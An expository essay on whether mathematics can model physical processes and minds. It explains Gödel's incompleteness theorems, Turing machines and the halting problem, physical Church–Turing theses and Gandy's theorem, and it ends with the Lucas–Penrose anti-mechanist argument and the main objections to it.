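# Whether mathematics can model any physical process, including the mind, and what incompleteness rules out

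## Formal systems, computation and Gödel's theorems

Philosophers, logicians and physicists disagree about whether mathematics can model every physical process, including the human mind. Supporters argue that programs are mathematics and brains obey physical law, so a program could in principle simulate a brain. Opponents often cite Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. The usual reply is that the theorems apply only where something infinite is involved, and a mind is finite.

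Judging either the objection or the reply takes some logic, starting with what a formal system is.

### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms (statements accepted without proof) and a set of rules for deriving further statements from them, both explicit enough that a machine could check every step. A small example is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, whose seven axioms describe zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation, which takes each number to the next. If x′ stands for the successor of x, then 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′.

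A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Here is a proof in Q that 1 + 1 = 2. The second axiom above gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The first gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Together they give 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. Checking this proof takes no insight, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* makes it part of the definition that a mechanical method can always tell whether a list of formulas is a proof.

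A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. One axiom of Q is that zero is not the successor of any number, so adding 0′ = 0 as an eighth axiom would make the system inconsistent. The system would then prove every statement in its language, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Q is not complete. It proves that 0 + 0 = 0, that 0 + 1 = 1, and so on for each number, but it neither proves nor refutes the general statement that 0 + x = x for every x. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, closes this gap by adding the principle of induction to Q. Under this principle, if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. Peano arithmetic can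 then prove the general statement in a couple of lines. It was reasonable to hope that Peano arithmetic was complete, and David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, assumed in 1928 that it was.

### What the two theorems state

The first incompleteness theorem is that if a formal system F is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and contains enough arithmetic (Robinson arithmetic, Q, suffices), then its language contains a statement that F can neither prove nor refute. The second theorem is that F, if it contains slightly more arithmetic, cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency.

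Complete systems exist if any one of the conditions is dropped. A system that takes every true statement about the whole numbers as an axiom is consistent and complete, but no program could list its axioms. An inconsistent system is also complete, but it is useless because it proves every statement.

The most interesting theories that escape incompleteness are those that do not meet the arithmetic condition. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers with only addition is complete, and Thoralf Skolem showed the same for only multiplication in 1930. Alfred Tarski later proved completeness for elementary Euclidean geometry and for the elementary theory of the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. Although the real numbers include the whole numbers, no formula in the language of the real-number theory picks out the whole numbers, so general claims about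 them cannot be stated in it. All these theories are also decidable, meaning that a program can determine whether any given sentence of the language is a theorem.

### How the first proof works

Gödel began by turning statements into numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* follows a version of his scheme in which "=" has the number 5 and "0" has the number 6, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes 6, 5, 6. Raising the first three primes to those powers and multiplying the results gives 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶ = 243,000,000. A whole number breaks up into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from the number. A proof is a list of formulas, and it gets a number by the same method.

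Checking a proof is mechanical, so once formulas and proofs have numbers, it becomes a calculation with numbers. There is therefore an arithmetical formula, Prf(x, y), that holds exactly when x is the number of a proof in F of the formula numbered y. F can prove or refute Prf(x, y) for any two particular numbers. "The formula numbered y is provable in F" then becomes "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)", which logicians shorten to Prov(y).

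The third step starts with a formula that has one variable, y, and means "the formula that results from taking formula number y and putting the number y in place of its variable is not provable in F." This formula has its own number, n. Putting n in place of y gives a sentence, G, which is true exactly when the formula that results from taking formula number n and putting n in place of its variable is not provable in F. That formula is G itself. So G is true if and only if F does not prove G, and F can prove this equivalence.

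The proof needs and establishes only that G, the Gödel sentence of F, has the same truth value as "G is unprovable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore advises caution about popular accounts that describe G as stating its own unprovability.

Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes that proof, and F can check the number by calculation, so F proves Prov(G). But F also proves that G is equivalent to the negation of Prov(G), so F proves the negation of G and is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. G is true exactly when F does not prove it, so if F is consistent, G is true.

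The other half of the proof must show that F cannot disprove G. If F proved the negation of G, it would prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. This is not a contradiction, because no finite list of those denials conflicts with the claim that such a number exists. Gödel excluded this case with an assumption stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, paraphrases as saying that for every proof of it there is a shorter disproof. If F proves or disproves that sentence, a search through finitely many strings of symbols exposes a contradiction.

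The second theorem follows from the first with little extra work. The argument that a consistent F does not prove G uses only elementary reasoning about numbers, which F can formalize. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved that F is consistent, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. John von Neumann, who was in the audience when Gödel announced the first theorem in September 1930, worked out the second theorem himself and wrote to Gödel about it that November.

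### Unprovable in which system?

Both theorems are about proof in a particular system. Adding G to F as a new axiom makes G provable, but the enlarged system then has its own Gödel sentence, as does every further enlargement whose axioms a program can list. A system's consistency can sometimes be proved with methods from outside that system. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

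*What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) collects differing interpretations from people who know the theorems well. The philosopher Rebecca Goldstein emphasises that formal rules do not capture everything people know to be mathematically true. Critics of mechanism, the view that some Turing machine can do whatever a human mind can do, at least in mathematics, rely on a similar idea. The logician Rachael Alvir points out that Gödel expressly denied in his 1931 paper that his results conflicted with Hilbert's formalist standpoint. She adds that he often discussed an endless sequence of ever stronger systems, in which every well-posed question might eventually have an answer. In her view, the theorems alone do not show that any mathematical question is unanswerable.

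Alvir is right about the logic. The first theorem provides, for each system, a statement that that particular system cannot settle, but it does not provide a statement that no system can settle. Much of what people hope to conclude from Gödel about minds or physics needs the stronger claim, or something like it.

### Turing machines

The definition of a formal system depends on the idea of a mechanical check, but in 1931 nobody had a precise account of what "mechanical" meant. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by analysing how a person calculates on paper. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and needs only a limited number of states of mind, since if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. Instead of using more complicated states of mind, the person can write more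 symbols on the paper.

A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape, divided into squares, that never runs out. It scans one square at a time. Its condition and the symbol on that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. One of Turing's first examples has four conditions. It prints 0, skips a square, prints 1, skips a square and starts again, producing 010101... without end. Alonzo Church and Gödel proposed quite different definitions of computability in the same years, and all of these definitions turned out to cover the same functions. This is much of the reason most logicians accept that Turing's definition captures mechanical calculation in general.

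A machine's table of instructions is a finite text, and Turing showed how to write it as a single whole number. One machine can therefore take another's description as its input. Turing used this to design a universal machine, which reads the description of any machine from its tape and computes the same sequence as that machine by looking up each step in the description. Modern computers work on the same principle, but their memory is limited.

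### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case, and the proof fits in a paragraph.

Suppose a program H could determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. We could then use H to build another program, D, which takes a program p as its input. D uses H to determine whether p would halt when given its own text as input. If p would halt, D loops forever, and if p would not, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

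Textbooks usually credit Turing with proving that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, point out that the word "halt" does not occur in Turing's paper, whose machines are supposed to run forever. Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to halting. The familiar argument is in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

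Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when, as here, no single program answers all of them correctly. The term applies to the class because, for any one program, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer. The only difficulty is knowing which. Many authors also call a single sentence "undecidable" when a given system neither proves nor refutes it, which is a different property.

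The two properties are still closely linked. Suppose a formal system is complete, sound (it proves only truths), and able to express statements about Turing machines, which arithmetic can do through coding. To find out whether a given machine halts, we could list the system's proofs one after another until one ends in "this machine halts" or "this machine never halts". One of the two must turn up because the system is complete, and it must be correct because the system is sound. This would solve the halting problem, so no such system exists. Aaronson prefers this way of proving Gödel's theorem because it needs no Gödel numbers.

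It proves a little less than Gödel and Rosser did, because soundness is a stronger assumption than consistency. Aaronson gets the full result with a modified problem. A program must always give an answer, which must be "accepts" if a given machine accepts and "rejects" if it rejects, but can be either if the machine runs for ever. No program can do this, by the same argument used against H, since one could build a machine that does the opposite of the program's answer and run it on itself. Yet a complete and consistent system would yield such a program. If a machine stops, the system can follow its run step by step and prove the outcome, so a consistent system never proves the wrong one. The system may prove something false about a machine that never stops, but either answer is allowed in that case.

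### Sentences of the form "for every number n"

A Gödel sentence G has the form "for every number n, n is not the number of a proof of G". A calculation can check this for any particular whole number n by decoding n and seeing whether the result is a proof of G.

Many ordinary mathematical statements have this form. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Any single case can be checked by calculation, and Explaining Science (2019) reports that computers have confirmed every case up to four million trillion, but this proves nothing about larger numbers. Such a statement is equivalent to the claim that some program never halts. For Goldbach's conjecture, the program tries the even numbers above 2 in order and stops at the first exception, so the conjecture is true exactly if the program runs for ever.

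If a statement that no number has some checkable property is false, a finite search will find a counterexample. If it is true, the search may go on forever, and a formal system may be unable to prove the statement. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 gives perhaps the plainest illustration. For any formal system that meets Gödel's conditions and never falsely proves that a number with some checkable property exists, there is an equation that has no whole-number solution, but the system cannot prove that it has none. The equation is built from whole numbers and unknowns using only addition and multiplication. Anyone can check that particular numbers fail to solve it, but the system cannot rule out all the infinitely many candidates together.

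Halting is likewise an unbounded question, because it sets no limit on the number of steps. Running a program for a million steps shows whether it halts within a million steps, and for a machine with limited memory, it is even computable whether the program ever halts. The Gödel sentence G also has bounded versions. F cannot prove G, but it can prove "No number below a trillion codes a proof of G" by a long but finite calculation.

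## The case that a brain can be simulated because physical law is computable

A Turing machine's instructions take it from each overall state (its internal condition, its position on the tape and what the tape contains) to the next. Physicists describe planets, gases and electric circuits in much the same way, and the case for simulating a brain starts from this resemblance.

1. A program is a mathematical object: a finite rule that takes each state of a machine to the next state.
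2. Physical laws are rules of the same kind. Given a system's present state, they yield its later states, or the probabilities of them.
3. A Turing machine can work out what those laws yield, to any accuracy asked for.
4. A brain is a finite physical system, and nothing in it breaks physical law or goes beyond it.
5. Therefore some program simulates the brain. It computes the brain's states over any stated time to any stated accuracy.

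Programs are mathematical by definition, but comparing them with physical systems requires a mathematical model of those systems. Szudzik (2012), in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, defines a deterministic model of a physical system as a set of states, a rule for each length of time t that takes every state to the state t later, and functions that give the observable quantities in each state. For a particle moving along a line at 3 metres per second, the states are positions and the rule takes x to x + 3t. A model of a brain would have the same form, but its states would be far more complicated.

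The conclusion follows logically from the premises, but the premises about physical law and brains are empirical, so a person could reject any of them without contradiction. A dualist, for instance, denies that physical law covers everything a brain does. Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a Turing machine can simulate it, because he thinks some mathematical insight depends on uncomputable processes in the brain.

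Physical laws can be mathematical without being computable, though informal versions of the argument tend to assume that one follows from the other. Since a whole number can stand for any program, there are only as many programs as whole numbers. There are strictly more functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, so Turing machines can compute only a tiny portion of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out. A law of nature could therefore be a definite function that no program computes.

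### A table, a short law and a computable law

"Mathematics can model it" can mean that a table could record what happened. If an instrument measured the voltage of every neuron in a brain once a millisecond for eighty years, to six digits, it would produce about 2.5 trillion readings per neuron. That is a finite list, and some program prints it. The same is true of any process, including one that follows no law. The table would not help with prediction, and it would not show how the brain would have responded to a different question. A bigger table could show that too, if a brain can take in only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a lifetime, but it would need a row for each possible history of inputs. A million bits of input allow 2^1,000,000 histories, a number with about 301,000 digits.

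It can also mean that there is a law shorter than the record. For example, the formula x + 3t can replace any number of measured positions. Most long strings of coin tosses, however, have no description much shorter than the string itself. Even when a short law exists, no general method finds the shortest one. Seth Lloyd, in *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013), applies this result to physics, where finding the most succinct laws is one of the main aims. The obstacle is again the halting problem. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints the data, a physicist would have to rule out every shorter program, including any still running that might yet print the data.

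The argument that a brain can be simulated depends on physical law being computable, meaning that a single program can take any starting state, length of time and desired accuracy, and return the later state to that accuracy. A law can be short without being computable. For example, the law "the lamp flashes on day n if and only if program number n halts" determines what the lamp does every day, but no program predicts every day correctly. A program containing a table of answers could cover any fixed number of days, so the difficulty arises only when one program must cover all of them. Similarly, it is true but almost empty to claim that some program would match the record of one particular brain over one lifetime. The substantial claim is that one program of manageable size works for every starting state, duration and accuracy.

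### Why the Church–Turing thesis is not enough

People often cite the Church–Turing thesis to support the computability premise. In its original form, the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a person can calculate by rote. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, stress that "computer" in the 1930s was a job title. Turing and Church had in mind an idealised clerk who never tires. Many textbooks now state the thesis without mentioning the clerk, which makes it look like a claim about machines in general, or about nature.

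The evidence for the Church–Turing thesis is very good, but it concerns what a person can calculate by hand, following fixed rules. Turing argued, for example, that a person changes only one symbol at a time. Robin Gandy, who had been Turing's student, noticed that this does not carry over to a machine that prints any number of symbols at once. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to the state of their neighbours, every cell updates simultaneously and the grid can be as large as one likes. A Turing machine can simulate the Game of Life, but showing this takes a further argument. A storm, or the chemistry of a synapse, is even less like a person calculating by hand.

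The philosopher Jack Copeland calls it the "Church–Turing fallacy" to suppose that the Church–Turing thesis shows a Turing machine can simulate the mind. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) gives examples. John von Neumann wrote in 1951 that a suitable network of idealised neurons could realise any behaviour that someone can put "completely and unambiguously" into words. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard digital computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time "can compute any rule-governed input–output function". The halting function is a counterexample to the Churchlands' claim. Its rule, "answer 1 if the program halts and 0 if it does not", is clear, but no computer can follow it correctly in every case.

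Piccinini's second objection is to the claim that the brain is itself a computer. He argues that even if a Turing machine could simulate every physical process, brains would be computational only in the sense that everything else is, which would explain nothing about thinking in particular. I think he is right, but this doesn't weaken the argument that a brain can be simulated, because something can be simulated without being a computer, as storms are in weather forecasting.

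### Modest, bold and super-bold theses

A claim about physical systems in general needs its own evidence. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, separate three claims of this kind.

The modest physical thesis is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing system computes. As Piccinini notes, this implies only that if a brain is a computing mechanism, it cannot compute anything that a Turing machine can't. A brain that did something other than compute could still behave uncomputably.

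The bold physical thesis is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy, whether or not the system computes anything. If this is true, it applies to brains, because they are finite physical systems.

The super-bold physical thesis is that every question about a physical system's behaviour is decidable, including unbounded questions. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky gave two examples: whether the solar system is stable and whether a given motion ever repeats. Calculating where the planets will be on any chosen date does not settle whether one will eventually fly off.

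The super-bold thesis entails the bold thesis, which entails the modest one. The argument about brains needs the bold thesis to hold only for brains. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of the three is true. All three differ from the engineer Konrad Zuse's proposal that the universe is a computer, which Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak reject in *Zuse's Thesis*.

Two physicists proposed versions of the bold thesis in 1985. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, expected universal computers to be as powerful as any system that could physically exist, "so that they can simulate any physical system". His condition was that information has a finite density and travels at a finite rate, in a space with finitely many dimensions.

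Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, went further, proposing that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realised with finite resources. A machine operates by finite means if, in each step, only a finite part of it moves, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule governing the motion has a finite statement. The simulation is perfect if every possible result has the same probability in the machine as in the system, so that no experiment on the outputs could tell them apart.

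A Turing machine cannot meet this standard if classical physics is true. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than a Turing machine has finite inputs. Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer, which computes only the functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can. He proved that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a limited number of distinguishable states. Perfect simulation is possible because no real system is completely isolated, so noise always blurs its evolution a little. Deutsch showed that a blurred evolution is an exact probabilistic mixture of evolutions that the computer can run. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2015) presents his principle as the claim that a universal computer should be able to simulate any physical process, but omits that the computer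 in his proof is a quantum one.

Deutsch insisted that the principle is empirical. In his view, even ordinary arithmetic is computable only because the laws of physics happen to allow devices that add and multiply. A physical theory could consistently predict a device that solved the halting problem. The prediction would be testable, because an ordinary computer could refute it by finishing a program that the device had classed as running for ever. Deutsch left open whether all finite systems in nature obey his principle, but he thought the physics of black holes counted in its favour, because it suggests a limit on the number of states in any bounded region.

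### Gandy's theorem

Wolfram's condition about finite density and finite speed had already appeared in the proof of a theorem Gandy published in 1980 about what he called discrete deterministic mechanical devices. According to Sieg and Byrnes's *An abstract model for parallel computations* (1999), Turing traced the limits on calculation to human memory, while Gandy appealed to physics. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computation* (2007) reports that Gandy made two physical assumptions, that a device's smallest parts cannot be below a certain size and that no change spreads faster than light.

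Gandy's own formulation uses a good deal of set theory. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate it as five assumptions about the world:

- Space is uniform. A region has the same possible states, and obeys the same law, wherever it is.
- Time is uniform, so the law does not change.
- A region of finite size has only finitely many possible states.
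- Influences travel at a limited speed. There is a time T such that the state of a region T later depends only on the present state of that region and its surroundings out to distance 1.
- At the start everything outside some finite region is in a blank state, and at every later time all but a finite region is still blank.

Given these assumptions and the initial state, a program can compute the state of the whole system after any number of intervals of length T. If space is divided into cubes with sides of length 1, each cube has finitely many possible states, and because space is uniform, the list is the same for every cube. After a time T, the state of a cube depends only on its own earlier state and those of the 26 cubes that touch it. A finite table can therefore list the middle cube's next state for every combination of 27 states. With two possible states per cube, the table has 2^27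 rows, about 134 million. Because space and time are uniform, the same table applies to every cube and every interval.

The program starts from a list of the cubes that are not blank. It looks up the next state of these cubes and their neighbours, writes a new list, and repeats. A blank cube with only blank neighbours stays blank, so the list is always finite. After k rounds the program has the state at time kT.

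Arrighi and Dowek also show that the theorem fails if any one of its assumptions is dropped. For some sets of numbers, such as the numbers assigned to programs that halt, no program can decide which numbers belong. If the law could vary from place to place, cube number i might flip its state exactly when i belongs to such a set, and anybody could read off the answers. If the law could vary over time, one cube might do the same at step i. If a single cube could have infinitely many states, it might hold a whole number and apply an uncomputable function to it in one step. If influences had no speed limit, a cube at the end of a row might respond to the row's length at once. And if the starting state could be infinitely complicated, it might already contain the answers. Nobody has found any of these in nature, but they show that the computability of physical law depends on physical facts that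 could have been otherwise.

A brain receives input from its surroundings, so a simulator must either be given a record of that input or simulate the surroundings as well. This seems a minor difficulty. The assumption about finitely many states is more serious, and critics of Gandy also question how general his principles are. Copeland and Shagrir accept the theorem but describe idealised physical machines that fall outside its scope. But Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, find it hard to imagine a device anyone could build that violates the principles. They note that Gandy needed relativity because in Newton's physics a rigid rod of any length would transmit a push instantly.

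### The quantum version

Quantum theory contradicts the assumption that a finite region has finitely many states. The state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, consists of two numerical weights, one for 0 and one for 1. The squares of their sizes give the probabilities of measuring 0 or 1. The weights can vary continuously, so even a single qubit has infinitely many states.

A measurement of a qubit nevertheless has only two possible results, so Arrighi and Dowek replace "finitely many states" with "finitely many possible measurement results". They also require the weights to belong to a set of numbers that a program can handle exactly, such as the fractions together with a few numbers like the square root of 2. Otherwise, a weight's digits could encode which programs halt, and repeated measurements would gradually reveal them. They add the standard quantum requirement of unitarity,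 which means the evolution is reversible and keeps the probabilities adding up to 1.

Entanglement adds a difficulty, because the state of two entangled regions contains correlations that are missing from separate descriptions of each. A program therefore cannot update each cube separately and put the results together. Arrighi and Dowek get around this with a theorem that Arrighi had proved with Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner. According to the theorem, a unitary evolution that respects the speed limit splits into local operations. The construction gives every cube a spare copy. For each cube, it runs the evolution backwards, swaps the cube with its spare, and runs the evolution forwards again. The combined operation affects only the spare and the cube's neighbourhood, so a finite table of numbers describes it. Doing this for every cube, and then swapping all the cubes with their spares,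 reproduces one step of the evolution. The program has to apply these local operations only around the finitely many cubes that are not blank.

Quantum theory alone does not guarantee this result. Its basic postulates allow any unitary operation, and the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that one such operation takes the number of a program and outputs whether the program halts. The extra assumptions about density and speed exclude it. Arrighi and Dowek ask whether the density assumption is compatible with modern physics, since dividing space into cells may single out some directions over others. The computability premise still has reasonable support, but that support rests on assumptions that physicists have not established. Any uncomputable process in nature would have to violate at least one of them.

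### A neuron, to any accuracy

The equations neuroscientists use treat voltage and time as continuous, so the theorems about cubes do not apply to them directly. But the bold thesis requires only approximation, and a simple model of a neuron shows how close the approximation must be.

In this model the neuron gains charge from its input and steadily leaks it away. Let V be its voltage above rest in millivolts and t the time in milliseconds. The time constant, which measures how slowly the charge leaks, is 10 ms. The input would hold the voltage at 25 mV if nothing else happened, and the neuron fires when V reaches 20. The equation is

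dV/dt = (25 − V)/10.

If V starts at 0, the solution is V = 25(1 − e^(−t/10)). The neuron fires when e^(−t/10) falls to 1/5, at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16.09 ms.

Most equations in science can't be solved with a formula of this kind, so programs usually proceed in small steps. With steps of length h, a program replaces V with V + h(25 − V)/10 at each step. If h is 1 ms, V goes from 0 to 2.5, 4.75 and then 6.775. V is 19.85 after 15 steps and 20.37 after 16, so the computed spike time is 16 ms. Steps of 0.1 ms give 16.1 ms, and steps of 0.01 ms give 16.09 ms.

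The 1 ms answer is accurate partly by luck, because rounding up to a whole step offsets the program's tendency to raise the voltage too fast. The voltage at 10 ms is a fairer test. Its exact value is 15.80 mV, and the program's value is too high by 0.48 mV with steps of 1 ms, 0.046 mV with steps of 0.1 ms and 0.0046 mV with steps of 0.01 ms. With small enough steps, the error can be made as small as required.

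The program can also bound its error, which matters for the bold thesis. Each step introduces an error of at most 0.125h² mV, and the leak shrinks the errors already made, so the total error never exceeds 1.25h mV. Steps of 0.0008 ms therefore give the voltage to within 0.001 mV. "To any accuracy" means that one program can take the desired accuracy as an input, choose the step size and return an answer guaranteed to be that accurate.

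A real neuron's time constant would not be exactly 10. It would presumably be some real number with endless digits, and most real numbers have no program that produces their digits. Piccinini argued in 2011 that physical processes therefore keep turning uncomputable quantities into other uncomputable quantities, which no Turing machine can do. Copeland and Shagrir reply that the machine needs only approximations. In Szudzik's example of a moving particle, if the starting position is between a and b, and the elapsed time is between c and d, the particle's position is between a + 3c and b + 3d. Narrower input ranges give a narrower output range, whether or not the true values are computable. Turing thought that "everything really moves continuously", and this is no obstacle to simulation so long as small differences in the input make only small differences in the output.

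A small error in the input can sometimes change whether a neuron fires. If the input is exactly 20 mV, the voltage keeps approaching the threshold but never reaches it, so the neuron never fires. With 20.001 mV, it fires after about 99 ms. A program given this input only to within 0.01 mV cannot determine whether the neuron will fire, and everything the neuron is connected to may depend on that. Other systems magnify small differences over time. If every step doubles them, predicting k steps ahead takes about k more binary digits of the starting state. The simulation then needs more computation and the measurements are harder to make, but the program still needs only finitely many digits for any stated time.

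If some events in a brain are truly random, no program can be relied on to produce the sequence that actually occurs. Copeland and Shagrir consider the bold thesis false in a universe that can generate random digits without end, because an infinite random sequence is uncomputable. Supporters of the argument about brains can adopt Deutsch's standard and require only that the simulation give each outcome the right probability. Such a simulation shows what the brain might do and how likely each possibility is. That is less than many people expect from the word "simulate", but the brain itself might also behave differently if it were run a second time.

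### Speed, the missing model and unbounded questions

Somebody could accept every premise and still expect that nobody will ever run such a simulation. Wolfram argued that many physical systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can find the outcome substantially faster than following each step. Quantum systems are even harder to simulate on an ordinary computer. The state of n qubits has 2^n weights, so 300 qubits need about 2 × 10^90 of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ladha and colleagues note that what is computable in principle may not be computable in practice. How much this matters for brains depends on how detailed the simulation must be. The program for the simple neuron does a few sums per step, and nobody knows whether a network of somewhat more detailed neurons would be enough.

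The argument also does not provide the program, only the conclusion that one exists. As Piccinini explains, scientists can build a numerical simulation when they know a system's equations and have a method for approximating them. Finding the equations for a particular brain, with the right constants and starting state, is a separate and possibly much harder problem.

Even with a correct model and a fast computer, some questions could remain unanswerable. Wolfram's example was the cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life. A program can show whether a pattern dies out within any given number of steps, but for some rules no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever die out. The same can be true of the neuron when it is connected to a computer with unlimited memory that sends it 25 mV if the computer's program halts, and nothing otherwise. A simulator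 can calculate the neuron's voltage at any given time, but no program can determine, for every program the computer might be running, whether the neuron will ever fire.

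## The claim that Gödel's theorem puts minds beyond any machine

The argument that a program could simulate a brain would fail if people could do something that no program can. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose think mathematics provides an example. They argue that a person can see that the Gödel sentence of a consistent formal system is true, although the system cannot prove it. If this separates people from every possible machine, mechanism is false, and either the mind is more than the working of the brain or the physics of the brain is not computable.

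Most philosophers and logicians are unconvinced by the argument. But Cheng (2019) notes in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* that they agree much less about what is wrong with it. This is partly because the argument comes in several versions, and later ones avoid some of the mistakes in earlier ones.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, starts from the fact that a machine has a finite number of parts and built-in assumptions, and so can perform only a finite number of types of operation. Someone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of proof. Each run of the machine then corresponds to a proof, and everything the machine can put forward as true is a theorem of the corresponding formal system. Lucas allows the machine a randomising device, such as a counter of decaying radium atoms, provided that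 it selects only among steps that the rules permit.

Suppose this machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic. Its formal system has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot prove, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. The person can do something the machine can't, so the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind. The same argument applies to any such machine, so Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model.

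A mechanist could add the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom, but the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Because constructing Gödel sentences is a routine procedure, the mechanist could instead program a machine to construct and accept them one after another without end. Lucas replies that a finite rule still generates the whole infinite series, so the improved machine also corresponds to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence.

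Turing had already called such victories petty in 1950, because each is over one machine and some other machine could answer the question correctly. Lucas answers that he is not trying to show that minds are superior. He accepts that machines do many things better than people, and that the question they fail on is "niggling". He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a definite machine and Lucas then looks for something that a mind can do and the machine can't. If Lucas can always win, no single machine does everything that a mind does.

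### Who can see that the sentence is true?

The standard objection goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Gödel's reasoning lets a person see, for any machine, that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, as the proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, the person also has to know that the machine is consistent. Lucas needs a reason to think that people can know this when the machine can't prove it.

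People sometimes can't see whether a machine is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives an example that uses the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that no number has a certain checkable property. Suppose a machine's axioms are those of Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, some number has the property, Peano arithmetic can verify this by calculation, and the machine is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the machine is consistent. Seeing that the machine is consistent is therefore exactly as hard as settling the hypothesis.

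Nobody had settled the statement when Koellner was writing, and reflecting on Gödel's theorem, however long he did it, would not have told Lucas whether the machine's Gödel sentence was true. Any unsettled statement of the same form gives another machine like this.

No Turing machine can determine, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. A defender of Lucas could say that an ideal mathematician with unlimited time would be able to. Koellner points out that this assumes she surpasses every machine, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

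The logician Stanisław Krajewski also proved that trying to beat every machine by a fixed method leads to contradiction if a program can carry out the method. Cheng restates and generalises this result. Suppose that for every consistent machine, the method returns a statement which that machine never produces. Some machine, M, produces exactly the statements that the method ever returns. If those statements were consistent, M would be a consistent machine, and the method would return a statement that M never produces. But M produces everything that the method returns. So the statements are inconsistent, and anyone who asserted all of them would be contradicting himself.

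With Gödel's own construction, Lucas's argument fails for inconsistent machines, because their Gödel sentences are false. He therefore has to exclude those machines, but no program can decide for every machine whether it is inconsistent.

### Knowing one's own consistency

Lucas's better answer is that he knows he is consistent. He does not claim to recognise every consistent machine. If a mechanist proposes a machine as a model of Lucas, the machine must be consistent because Lucas is, so he can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true.

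The second incompleteness theorem seems to prevent a mind from showing that it is consistent, because a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas replies that the theorem limits only formal proofs within a system, and that a mind can also rely on informal arguments for its own consistency. He argues that when people contradict themselves, they are making mistakes, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that they withdraw one of the two statements when somebody points out the conflict. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement in its language, whereas a person who would assert anything at all has "lost his mind". Lucas also thinks that we have to assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible.

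These are good reasons to believe that people try to be consistent, but they do not rule out a contradiction that nobody has found yet. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking before it turned out to be inconsistent. Its users had not been willing to assert just any statement. They hadn't yet found the derivation of a contradiction, and a machine with a well-hidden inconsistency could behave just as sensibly for a very long time.

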